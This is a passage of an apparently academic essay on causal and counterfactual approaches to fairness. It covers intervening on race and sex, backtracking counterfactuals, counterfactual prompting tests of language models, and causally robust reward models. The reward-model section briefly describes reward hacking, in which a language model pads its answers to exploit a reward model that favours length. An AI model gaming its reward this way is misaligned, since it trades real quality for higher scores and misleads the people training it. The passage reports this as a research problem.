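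*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes a similar argument about causal diagrams. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that each equation can change while the others stay the same. Without modularity, interventions, direct effects and path-specific effects aren't well defined.

They use religion as an example. A diagram might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing in papal infallibility. But these practices and beliefs are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, which philosophers call a constitutive relation, rather than effects of it. If all Catholics started attending synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass on Sundays, a modular diagram would imply that "Catholic" still meant the same and had all its other effects.

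Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex is similar. In their view, part of what sex means in our society is that more men than women apply to mathematics departments and that people associate mathematics with men. Causal diagrams of the Berkeley admissions case instead show sex as a cause of which department people apply to. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, a test that changes sex while holding the department fixed would also hold fixed part of what it is supposed to change.

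In their most persuasive example, an admissions officer rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because attached earlobes have no wider social meaning. If schools had long steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the same rejection would be a different kind of wrong. So the patterns that a diagram treats as separate effects of sex help explain why a direct effect of sex on admission is objectionable.

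### How far the objection reaches

Unlike the tie among the hours of a day, these ties don't make any combination of features impossible. Plenty of women apply to mathematics departments. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic may skip Mass and reject the Pope, and their claim is about the category rather than each member. An invariance constraint on sex therefore still restricts how a model scores real applicants. Whatever sex consists in, a tester can also change only the entry for sex on a form, because the entries are separate inputs to the model.

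The objection casts doubt on how much we can conclude when a model passes the test. A model that ignores the entry for sex may still penalise features that are part of what it is to be a woman in a particular society. The objection is a more serious problem for counterfactual fairness, because that approach needs equations for what a person's life would have been like if her sex had been different, and these equations have to stay the same when her sex changes.

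Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't explain how to tell a constitutive feature from an effect. If everything that correlates with sex were part of sex, we could no longer say that women earn less because of how employers treat women, yet that seems to be a true causal claim. They propose constitutive diagrams, which would show what social facts make up a category, but they don't work out how to test a model with one.

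*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion by examining theories of race. Sceptics deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to change. Constructivists keep the concept to fight injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that it can be varied apart from that purpose. They call the remaining view, that race is a biological trait, scientifically outdated. They conclude that counterfactual fairness can require an incoherent theory of social categories.

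The step about constructivism seems hasty, because someone can believe that society created racial categories and still ask what would have happened if it had put a particular person in a different one. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about a person the same, although it allows the effects of race to change too.

Kasirzadeh and Smart's second argument is harder to answer. To judge whether "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan" is true, we have to decide which imagined worlds are similar enough to ours, and people with different experience of race may reasonably decide differently. A causal model doesn't settle the question, because somebody had to choose its variables and arrows. Kasirzadeh and Smart don't reject all counterfactuals, but they list ten kinds of assumption that developers should state first,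 including what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what is lost by turning it into a variable.

### Changing only what the decision-maker perceives

Kusner and colleagues had anticipated some of this when they proposed counterfactual fairness. They suggested that researchers could intervene on how others perceive a person's race, even if they couldn't intervene on race itself. Many social scientists take this approach. The treatment then happens to the decision-maker, and the applicant stays as she is. A study of prosecutors, for instance, might estimate the average difference

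Y(perceived as Black, x) − Y(perceived as white, x),

where Y is 1 if the prosecutor brings charges and x stands for everything else in the case file.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that perceptions can't always be separated either. They imagine an anthropologist called Ursula in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a scene in which a woman moves her lips and waves a small stick, and records whether they scream. In one version the woman has warts and a pointed hat, and in the other she has neither. Although the woman's movements are the same in both, Ursula's subjects see a witch casting a spell in the first and a woman waving a branch and talking to herself in the second. Ursula might say that she changed only the woman's perceived status and held her behaviour fixed, but she also changed the action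 her subjects perceived.

Psychologists have found something similar with race. In work that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite, people were more likely to see a push as violent if they took the person pushing to be Black. Clothing also affects how people perceive race, since people were more likely to classify someone in high-status clothes as white. Other studies found that typically Black names lead people to form beliefs about income and criminal records.

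Suppose a study of prosecutors controls for criminal records. If beliefs about criminality are part of perceiving someone as Black, controlling for records removes part of the effect the study set out to measure. The researchers might still be right to do it, because they think people with the same record should get the same treatment. But then a moral view about who deserves equal treatment determines what they hold fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept this and think discrimination can still be tested, but they want researchers to state both their account of what people perceive and their view of what equal treatment requires.

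The first of these is easier for someone testing a scoring model that reads a form than for a prosecutor, because the tester knows exactly which entry changed and can compute how the model's use of the other entries depends on it. The second is no easier, because somebody still has to justify the list of entries that stay fixed.

### Changing the background instead of the laws

A more radical reply is to give up interventions, and with them the need for modularity. An intervention makes its supposition true by overriding one of the causal laws. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the laws and traces the supposition back to the earlier or background conditions that would have had to differ.

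Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, a paper from November, give a simple example. A stop signal S controls two production lines, A and B, each of which stops exactly when the signal is on:

A = S and B = S.

The signal is on and both lines have stopped, so S = A = B = 1. If line A had kept running, would line B have kept running too? An intervention sets A to 0 and cuts its link to the signal. The signal stays on, so line B still stops. With backtracking, line A could have kept running only if the signal had been off, so line B would also have kept running. Liu and colleagues think that both answers are correct and that the choice between them depends on whether the question is about tampering with line A or about how things could have gone differently under the same laws.

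Backtracking never produces an impossible input, because every imagined case obeys the original equations. It also changes which models count as fair when features share a cause. Suppose the country an applicant's parents came from determines both her nationality and her first language, and a lender's model uses her first language. Changing her nationality by intervention leaves her first language the same, so the model is counterfactually fair with respect to nationality. With backtracking, she would have had a different nationality only if her parents had come from another country, so her first language would also have been different, and perhaps her score. Backtracking therefore detects the use of first language as a proxy for nationality, which counterfactual fairness permits.

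That can be an advantage, but it changes what "because of" means. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) defines a cause in a way that works with either kind of counterfactual. Roughly, A caused B if both happened and there is some true fact C such that, if A hadn't happened and C still held, B wouldn't have happened. A must also contain nothing superfluous. C specifies what "all else equal" holds fixed. But if we backtrack in the production example and hold nothing fixed, we conclude that line B would have kept running had line A kept running. Line A's stopping therefore passes the central part of the test for causing line B to stop, although neither line affects the other.

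### Which background conditions may differ?

Several different backgrounds can usually lead to the same imagined case. The hiring model, for example, adds two points for each year of experience and subtracts three for each year of age. An employee who started work 15 years ago at 25 and has taken five years off is now 40, with 10 years of experience. What would her score be if she had 11 years of experience?

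| What may differ | Experience | Age | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience itself, by intervention | 11 | 40 | +2 |
| Time since she started work | 11 | 41 | −1 |
| Length of her career breaks | 11 | 40 | +2 |
| Both, with the smallest total change | 11 | 40.5 | +0.5 |

de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, a paper from October, argue that unrestricted backtracking is too permissive, because it lets every background condition vary, including irrelevant ones. They have the modeller choose a scope, which is the set of background terms that may differ, and hold all the others at their actual values. The second and third rows of the table are two such scopes. If the scope is too narrow, the supposition can't come true at all. If neither her starting date nor her breaks may differ, for example, she can't have 11 years of experience, and de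 Aguas and Jullum treat the question as having no answer. This is safer than the vacuous truth that Beckers and colleagues get for impossible settings, because a model can't pass a test that has no result.

The modeller also has to say how likely each change within the scope is. De Aguas and Jullum point out that ordinary data generally can't determine this, since nobody observes the same person with two different backgrounds. In fairness applications, a regulator may want an applicant's income to stay fixed, but a scope can fix only the background term of income, so income will still change if one of its causes does.

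Liu and colleagues propose choosing the background that differs least from the actual one, measured by the sum of squared differences. This gives the last row of the table, where she started work half a year earlier and took half a year less in career breaks. Their main contribution is for cases where the actual background is uncertain. An employer who knows only that she has 10 years of experience can't tell, for example, whether she started 15 years ago and took five years off or started 10 years ago and took none. Their method shifts the whole distribution of possible backgrounds as little as possible. A second version also requires the background terms to remain statistically independent of one another. Both versions assume that the causal equations are known, and Liu and colleagues tested them only on synthetic data.

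They describe the preference for small changes as a modelling choice, and the hiring example shows why that choice matters. Under this preference, more experience raises the employee's score by half a point, but another year of work, the case in the second row, still lowers it by a point. Backtracking with a well-chosen scope can therefore express the employer's promise about another year of work, which neither the direct nor the total effect of experience captured.

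### Fairness without changing the attribute

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) use backtracking to avoid imagining a change of race or sex. They hold the protected attribute fixed, suppose the decision was different, and ask what else about the person would explain it.

In the running example, a firm offers a job to anyone who belongs to the majority or has enough qualifications. Suppose qualifications have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the firm's threshold is 0. In the imagined cases where a minority applicant gets an offer, her qualifications are always above 0 and average about 0.8. A majority applicant can get an offer with any qualifications, so the average is 0. With qualifications of −1, a majority applicant gets the job, but a minority applicant would have to gain a full unit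 to get it.

Bynum and colleagues turn the first comparison into a standard of equal opportunity. Let S\* be the imagined values of the features that count as opportunity, such as qualifications, and let Ŷ\* be the imagined decision. For every decision y and any two groups g and g′, the standard requires

P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y, group g) = P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y, group g′).

The firm violates this. They define effort separately, as the cost of getting from a person's actual features to the imagined ones.

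These calculations don't change any equation in the causal model, so they don't require modularity. A group can be any social category, whether or not its members share a trait. But the attribute is still a variable in the model, separate from qualifications. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could object to that separation, because the modeller has to decide which features belong to the category and which a person could change. Bynum and colleagues also warn that the measure of qualifications in their example may partly measure access to resources.

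### Is it still the same norm?

Bynum and colleagues acknowledge that they are asking a different question, and a model can satisfy their standard of equal opportunity while violating the original norm. Suppose qualifications are again distributed alike in both groups, and a firm ignores them and hires by lottery, taking 80% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants. If only qualifications count as opportunity, the firm meets the standard, because the two groups have the same distribution of qualifications both among those who get offers and among those who don't. An all-else-equal test would detect the violation, since changing an applicant's group changes her chance of a job from 20% to 80%. The new standard can therefore supplement a ban on using race but can't replace it.

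The ban itself may not need a counterfactual about race. Kohler-Hausmann thinks audit studies provide evidence of discrimination, even though they don't isolate an effect of race. The studies are convincing because most people believe that members of different groups with the same credentials should get the same treatment. An invariance constraint can express this belief if we read it as comparing two applicants of different races with the same credentials. Both applicants may exist, and nobody has to imagine what either would have been like as a member of another race. The lottery violates this constraint, and so does the firm that hires every majority applicant.

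This reading leaves open the moral question of which credentials should count. If the number of publications counts, for example, the constraint permits the university to refuse Clara tenure. Kohler-Hausmann's own definition of discrimination needs an account of what makes up the category and a theory of what is fair in light of it, and she supplies neither in full.

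## Can a prompt be changed in one respect only?

To test whether a language model treats men and women alike, researchers take a prompt, such as a description of a patient, change "he" to "she" and "male" to "female", leave the rest alone, and count how often the answer changes. This method, called counterfactual prompting, is the same all-else-equal test as changing one entry on a loan form. But a prompt has no separate entry for sex, and the words that convey it can also affect the model in other ways.

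*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a program for detecting toxic internet comments that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. The gap is so large that the identity term almost certainly caused it. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because language models often change their answers when only the wording changes.

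### Gender swaps and paraphrases

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave two language models 919 multiple-choice questions about diagnosing patients, leaving out any where gender was medically relevant. When they swapped the patient's gender, the 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%, and chance could easily explain the difference. The 14.9% therefore doesn't show that this model is especially sensitive to gender. The 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

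Yang and colleagues argue that every such edit is a compound treatment, a change that bundles the intended difference with other differences. A prompt can convey that a patient is a woman through pronouns or by stating her gender outright, and a model may respond differently to each version. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a treatment comes in several versions. Let z be the patient's gender, x the other facts and v the wording, and let w(x, z, v) be the resulting text. We would like to compare

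f(w(x, z, v)) with f(w(x, z′, v)),

but the words that say a patient is male can't also say that she is female. The tester actually compares f(w(x, z, v)) with f(w(x, z′, v′)). In a prompt, then, every attribute is entangled with its wording.

One way to deal with this is to specify the edit so precisely that the remaining choice of words makes no difference. Another is to try many wordings and check that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead test whether the edit changes answers more than a harmless paraphrase does.

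### Matching the length of the edit

This comparison is fair only if the two edits are about the same size. One model changed 6% of its answers to a question about patients when paraphrases changed 5% of a prompt's tokens (words or parts of words), and 14% when paraphrases changed 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore had another language model write paraphrases that changed about the same share of tokens as the edit under test. To match a one-word gender swap, for example, the paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

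They used this baseline to revisit MedPerturb, a study of medical advice that had found language models more sensitive than human experts to a patient's gender and writing style. For each of 100 patients, two models answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added expressions of uncertainty or made the language more colourful. With five measures of change, this gave 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, only 5 were significant, all involving colourful language and the smaller model. Even these effects may be slightly overstated, because some colourful edits were too long for any paraphrase to match.

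The method is strict, but it can still detect an effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than paraphrasing did. Making the patient a year older had almost no effect on the answers.

### The size and direction of a change

Counting changed answers misses any shift that doesn't cross the line between yes and no. If the probability of a yes falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still yes. Yang and colleagues recommend measures that compare the probabilities themselves, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

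KL = Σ P(k) log (P(k) / Q(k)),

where P and Q are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit. It is zero if nothing changes and about 0.05 in this example. In simulations, such measures detected effects that a count of changed answers mostly missed.

This divergence doesn't show which way the answers moved, so Yang and colleagues also estimate the direction by regression. Two models read 4,472 biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. The shift was consistent, but the models were usually far more certain than 50%, so the swap changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

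Direction also matters when a test finds no significant difference. Yang and colleagues re-examined a benchmark of 70 decisions about people, comparing a 60-year-old white man with 14 other profiles. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger model's log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, and the increases for the other three racial groups were at least 0.69. None of the 14 differences was significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase, but the five measures used in this test ignored direction. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds by 1 in half the cases and lowers them by 1 in the other half, while a change of race always raises them by 1. Both edits change the answers by about the same amount, but only the change of race consistently favours one group. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the groups alike.

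Yang and colleagues also warn that a null result doesn't prove there is no effect. Their medical datasets are small, and some paraphrases may change the meaning slightly, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The measures that compare probabilities require the model's token probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

### Does the baseline excuse the model?

A model that changes 14.9% of its diagnoses when the patient's gender changes violates an invariance constraint on gender, regardless of how it responds to paraphrases. Comparing the two rates helps developers find the cause. If paraphrases change as many diagnoses, the main problem is probably general instability, and training the model to ignore gender may not fix it. This is no better for the patient, because her diagnosis shouldn't depend on her doctor's wording either.

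The baseline also can't show whether an effect is appropriate, so Yang and colleagues first had to remove questions where gender was relevant to the diagnosis. It doesn't isolate gender itself either, because the result is an average over the particular wordings they used.

### What would a random model have answered?

Language models usually choose each token at random according to calculated probabilities, so they can give different answers to the same prompt. This makes it unclear what a model "would have answered" if the prompt had been different. Suppose a model says yes to the original prompt 70% of the time and to the edited prompt 50% of the time. If it has just said yes to the original, these percentages don't determine whether it would have said yes to the edited prompt on that occasion.

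Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that we can simply run the edited prompt, which gives a yes half the time. An earlier approach holds the random part of the process fixed. For example, a program could draw a number u between 0 and 1 and say yes to the original if u is below 0.7. If it also says yes to the edited prompt when u is below 0.5, and uses the same u, the chance of a second yes is 0.5 / 0.7, or 71%. If it says yes to the edited prompt when u is above 0.5 instead, the chance is 0.2 / 0.7, or 29%:

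| How the program chooses the second answer | Chance of a second yes | Share of all answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| New random draw | 50% | 50% |
| Same u, yes if below 0.5 | 71% | 20% |
| Same u, yes if above 0.5 | 29% | 80% |

All three have the same rates of yes for each prompt, so we can't use those rates to decide which is right. As with defiers, the rates don't determine how the two answers are linked. Beckers prefers the new draw because developers intend the choice of tokens to be random, and how a computer imitates randomness is an implementation detail. The existing methods hold the randomness fixed in a way that tends to keep answers close to the original. This helps compare several models with fewer samples, but it makes it harder to find small edits that change an answer. These methods also require access to the sampling process, which isn't available for the most popular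 commercial models.

When each run samples a new answer, a changed answer is weak evidence that the edit mattered. A model that outputs "yes" half the time will change its answer on half of reruns of the same prompt. It makes more sense to estimate the probability of each answer from repeated runs and compare the estimates for the original and edited prompts.

Yang and colleagues did this for the MedPerturb prompts, with ten runs each. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than rerunning the original prompt would produce. Only 2 of those also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The two tests use different statistics, so the paraphrase baseline may not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2, but allowing for randomness alone is clearly not enough.

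### When the answer ought to change

Sometimes a model's output should change when one word is swapped. Garg and colleagues compare "That's so gay" with "That's so straight". Only the first uses a common insult, so a good toxicity detector should rate it more toxic. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group.

They concentrate on comments that human raters had judged non-toxic. A harmless comment that mentions one group will usually stay harmless if the group is changed, but a toxic comment may rely on a stereotype about one group and make little sense about others. This is a reasonable shortcut, but results for harmless comments don't show whether the detector is more lenient about insults to some groups than to others.

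*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) includes instructions for annotators, who decide whether an edited text should get the same toxicity label as the original. One example that should get a different label is a sentence about not trusting velociraptors because they have no morals, since an insult to dinosaurs isn't toxic in the way an insult to people is. Whether a test relies on raters or a rule of thumb, somebody has to judge which differences may matter before a changed answer can count as a fault.

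Swapping one term can also produce an odd sentence. Garg and colleagues mention "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", which differ in two words. Replacing only the first word gives "Jews go to church". A detector might react to the mismatch rather than to the religion.

### Executives on low salaries

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found similar mismatches when they applied an earlier method that changes one concept at a time. The method changed an employee's position from entry-level to executive but left his salary below $3,000 a month, a combination that does not occur in their data. It also changed a breast cancer patient's age from her sixties to her thirties but kept her medical history, which included menopause at 40 or later. The executive is unlikely but possible, since the founder of a small firm might pay himself very little,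 whereas a woman in her thirties cannot have gone through menopause at 40 or later.

A paraphrase baseline doesn't correct this fault, because a paraphrase of the original still describes an ordinary entry-level employee. If the promotion changes the model's prediction more than the paraphrase does, the model may be responding to the higher position or to the strange combination of position and salary. Better wording wouldn't help either, because the prompt would still describe a badly paid executive.

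Mayne and colleagues instead took most of their comparisons from existing datasets. They grouped numbers such as ages into bands, looked for pairs of records that differed in at most two features, and turned each record into text with a fixed template, which kept most of the wording the same. For trolley problems, which have no such records, they generated the pairs themselves. Altogether they had 7,000 pairs.

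However, the test may no longer isolate one feature. If two employees differ in both position and salary, a different prediction could be due to either. This suited Mayne and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its next answer, including when features interact. Someone testing a constraint on position alone could use only pairs that match in everything else, which are rare when position and salary are closely tied.

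A dataset is also an imperfect guide to what can occur. The employee records are synthetic, so they may lack badly paid executives because of how somebody generated the data.

Researchers can avoid unlikely cases by inventing options whose features vary freely. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of imaginary drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. To remove the influence of safety, they could rate both drugs medium on it and leave the other ratings unchanged. This isolates one attribute, but it may not show how the same model would treat a CV, where age, education and experience depend on one another.

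### Letting the rest of the text follow

Another response is to let the changed attribute affect the rest of the text. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates job applicants' personal statements from a structural causal model, where gender influences an applicant's quality only through other features, such as education and work experience. To change the gender, the program recalculates the features that gender affects, as in a test of counterfactual fairness, and has the language model GPT-4o write a new statement from them. GPT-4o gets the same template and personal details as before and runs without random sampling. Comparing a model's responses to the two statements gives a total effect of gender.

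Toker and colleagues used these effects to judge easier ways of estimating a feature's influence, including having a language model edit the original text directly and finding a similar text in the dataset that already had the new value. Averaged over three datasets and five models, the direct edits had an error of 0.55 and the best of the matching methods 0.34, where 0 is perfect. Direct edits had beaten matching in earlier work on restaurant reviews, but in that work people had written the reference texts by editing the originals. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which isn't the same as working out what a change would cause.

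The method avoids badly paid executives if its equations are right, but they are plausible assumptions and the texts are artificial. GPT-4o may also word the unchanged facts differently in the new statement, so the problem of wording remains. A paraphrase baseline would be useful here too.

### Do models respond consistently to more of the same?

Monotonicity is harder to test in text than on a form, because a tester has to write a series of statements in which only one thing increases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built 100 "ladders" of seven statements, in which each statement describes a more desirable version of the same outcome than the one before. They started with 146 ladders and dropped those that failed another language model's checks, for instance because the order of the steps was unclear. Each tested model then chose between every step and 30 unrelated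 statements. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same alternative.

A model passes for a given ladder and alternative if its rate of choosing the ladder's statement never falls from one step to the next:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, but they didn't apply this ranking consistently when they compared a step with something else.

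A model that always chooses the alternative passes, because its rate is zero at every step, just as a loan model that ignores income satisfies a monotonicity constraint on income. Claude Opus 4.6 had unusually flat curves, and with reasoning on it showed a significant upward trend in 58% of cases, less often than any other configuration. Its high pass rate may therefore partly reflect a lack of response to the steps. GLM-4.5 Base, a model without the usual later training, passed only 10.1% of the time but showed a significant trend in 87.4% of cases.

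Reasoning raised the pass rate of all three versions of GPT-5.4, and the smallest version's rate rose from 25.3% to 58.2%. But the rate for GLM-4.5 Hybrid fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Pass rates were much lower for statements about personal freedom and religion than for those about life and species, perhaps because the training texts contain more disagreement about the first two.

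However, each step of a ladder had only one wording, so some of the failures may be due to wording and not to incoherent values. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) separates these explanations by varying both the step and the wording. In one scenario, a company's AI agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it because of the cost. The price rises in five steps, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Libert and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of the scenario for each price and ran each version 100 times.

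The monotonicity test averages over the paraphrases. As the price rises, the agent may stop recommending the upgrade, but it may not start again. The invariance test compares the paraphrases at a single price and subtracts the variation that random sampling would cause. For instance, if an agent recommends the upgrade half the time, its rate over 100 runs has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points even if wording makes no difference.

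In tests of nine leading models across three scenarios, merely paraphrasing the prompt changed how often an agent took an action by up to 99 percentage points, from almost never to almost always. No model was consistent in all three scenarios, and consistency in one did not predict consistency in the others.

The price of an upgrade is a good feature for such a test because it is a single number. In another scenario, a chemical spill grows from a contained leak to one that poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. This change adds new kinds of victims as well as more harm, so it is another compound treatment, though hardly anyone would dispute which spill is worse.

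Libert and colleagues suggest that alignment can't yet meaningfully apply to agents based on language models. That is a lot to conclude from three scenarios, all designed so that both options were morally defensible. Wording is most likely to change a decision when the reasons on each side are nearly equal, so a model whose choices vary with wording in these scenarios may still choose consistently when one option is clearly wrong.

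## Can training make a language model respond to one attribute alone?

If a language model's answers depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as wording, its developers can try to train the dependence away. Much of this training relies on a reward model, a program that scores answers. The developers adjust the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. To build the reward model, they collect pairs of answers to the same question, along with judgements of which is better, and fit the scores s so that

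P(A₁ preferred to A₂) = σ(s(A₁) − s(A₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points to 88%.

Developers want a reward model's score to rise with accuracy and to stay the same when only length or style changes. The first is a monotonicity constraint and the second is an invariance constraint. But accuracy and length are related, since an answer that includes a necessary step is usually longer than one that leaves it out. If the better answers in the training data are mostly the longer ones, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. A language model trained on its scores may then pad its answers, which is an example of reward hacking.

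### Training on rewritten answers

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes Crome, a method that adds artificial comparisons to the training data. The paper distinguishes causal attributes, which determine how good an answer is (such as accuracy and relevance), from spurious ones, which only correlate with quality in the data (such as length and formatting). Developers don't have to list the spurious attributes, which may be numerous and unknown.

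Suppose a question asks how to boil an egg. A second language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) lists the causal attributes. It then rewrites an existing answer to make it better or worse in one of them, for instance by getting the boiling time wrong, and the better version counts as preferred. Crome also attaches pairs of answers about eggs to an unrelated question, perhaps about tax law. Neither answer is any use there, so the pair counts as a tie, even if one answer is longer or more neatly laid out. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, training minimises

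−log σ(Δ) for a pair with a preferred answer, and

−½ (log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)) for a tie.

The first expression keeps falling as the preferred answer's score rises further above the other's, and the second is smallest when the scores are equal. Srivastava and colleagues keep only the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence.

They tested Crome on RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. With the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 as the starting point, the percentages of correct choices were as follows (RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons):

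| Reward model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

With Qwen2.5-7B as the starting point, Crome beat RRM by only 1.1 points on average and did worse in both chat categories.

A second benchmark, reWordBench, tests invariance more directly by changing the text in 23 ways that should preserve its meaning, such as paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant comments. Crome did better than the other two on 21 of them. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. So the training made the reward model more accurate overall but only slightly less sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter.

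### Should length follow accuracy?

Srivastava and colleagues define an ideal counterfactual in which changing one causal attribute also changes whatever that attribute affects, while the background conditions that produced the answer stay the same. For example, if the writer had known about a missing step, the answer would have been longer as well as more accurate. Nobody can compute this counterfactual for real texts, so Crome uses a language model to change one attribute and alter the others as little as possible. The ideal counterfactual corresponds to the attribute's total effect, and Crome's edit corresponds to its direct effect.

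Their mathematical analysis relies on assumptions that remove this difference. They prove that training on ideal rewrites recovers the influence of the causal attributes, with an error that barely grows with the number of spurious attributes. But the proof assumes that causal attributes never affect spurious ones, and that each rewrite holds the other causal attributes fixed. Under these assumptions, changing one causal attribute changes no other attribute, so the ideal rewrite and the minimal one are the same. The first assumption fails for accuracy and length, because making a response more accurate can change its length.

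A rewrite that improves accuracy will often add words, so the reward model may learn to prefer longer answers as well as more accurate ones. The ties partly correct for this by placing the same two answers under an unrelated question, where the longer answer should get no higher reward. This doesn't require anyone to write a version that differs only in length.

However, a reward model could multiply relevance by the sum of accuracy and length. It would give both egg answers a score of zero on the tax question, as the ties require, but still reward padding in answers to the right question. Training would need ties between relevant answers to rule this out. Srivastava and colleagues tried a variant that creates such ties by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse one's style. It did best of their variants on reWordBench, although the ties with unrelated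 questions did best on RewardBench. They note that the rewriter can't match the content exactly, so some of the tied answers aren't equally good.

### Rewriting twice

Imperfect rewrites also make it hard to find out what a trained reward model rewards. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) want to measure how much an attribute, such as positive sentiment, changes the reward when everything else about the answer stays the same. Comparing the average rewards of positive and negative texts could mislead, because the negative ones might also contain more typos. Having the language model GPT-4o rewrite each text doesn't solve the problem, because GPT-4o corrects typos even when told to change only the sentiment. Such a rewrite is a compound treatment, like the prompt edits described earlier.

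Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite, restoring the attribute's original value, and to compare the two rewritten versions with each other. For a text that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

R(second rewrite) − R(first rewrite)

instead of R(original) − R(first rewrite). Both rewritten versions have had their typos corrected, so the correction no longer affects the comparison.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One review, with typos in 30% of its words, received these rewards:

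| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Starting a review with a vowel seems to lower its score by two points when the effect is estimated from one rewrite, but not when it is estimated from two. Across all the reviews, the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero however many typos Reber and colleagues added, while the estimate from one rewrite got worse.

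The method provably gives the right average under two conditions. One is that the side effects of rewriting have the same distribution in both directions, which holds if GPT-4o corrects typos whether it is adding the attribute or removing it. Entangled attributes can violate this condition. Suppose GPT-4o makes an accurate 200-word answer less accurate by dropping a 50-word step, then restores the step to make the answer accurate again. If the reward model adds 0.01 points per word, the method wrongly attributes half a point to accuracy instead of length.

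The other condition is that the side effects do not change how much the attribute affects the reward. Suppose a reward model rewards helpfulness only in neatly formatted answers, and GPT-4o formats everything neatly. The method would then find a large effect of helpfulness, even though helpfulness does not affect the reward for the untidy originals.

Reber and colleagues suggest checking for errors by artificially correlating the attribute with something else in the data, as they did with vowels and typos, and seeing whether the estimate changes. This check wouldn't reveal the error about length, because the extra half point would be there regardless of the correlation in the data.

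When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, they found much smaller effects of length than those estimated from simple averages. The models' commonly reported bias towards long answers may therefore come mostly from how people measured it. One of the models was designed to remove several of another's biases, including the one towards length, but it had improved less than it seemed and may now penalise complexity.

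### Attributes that run together inside the model

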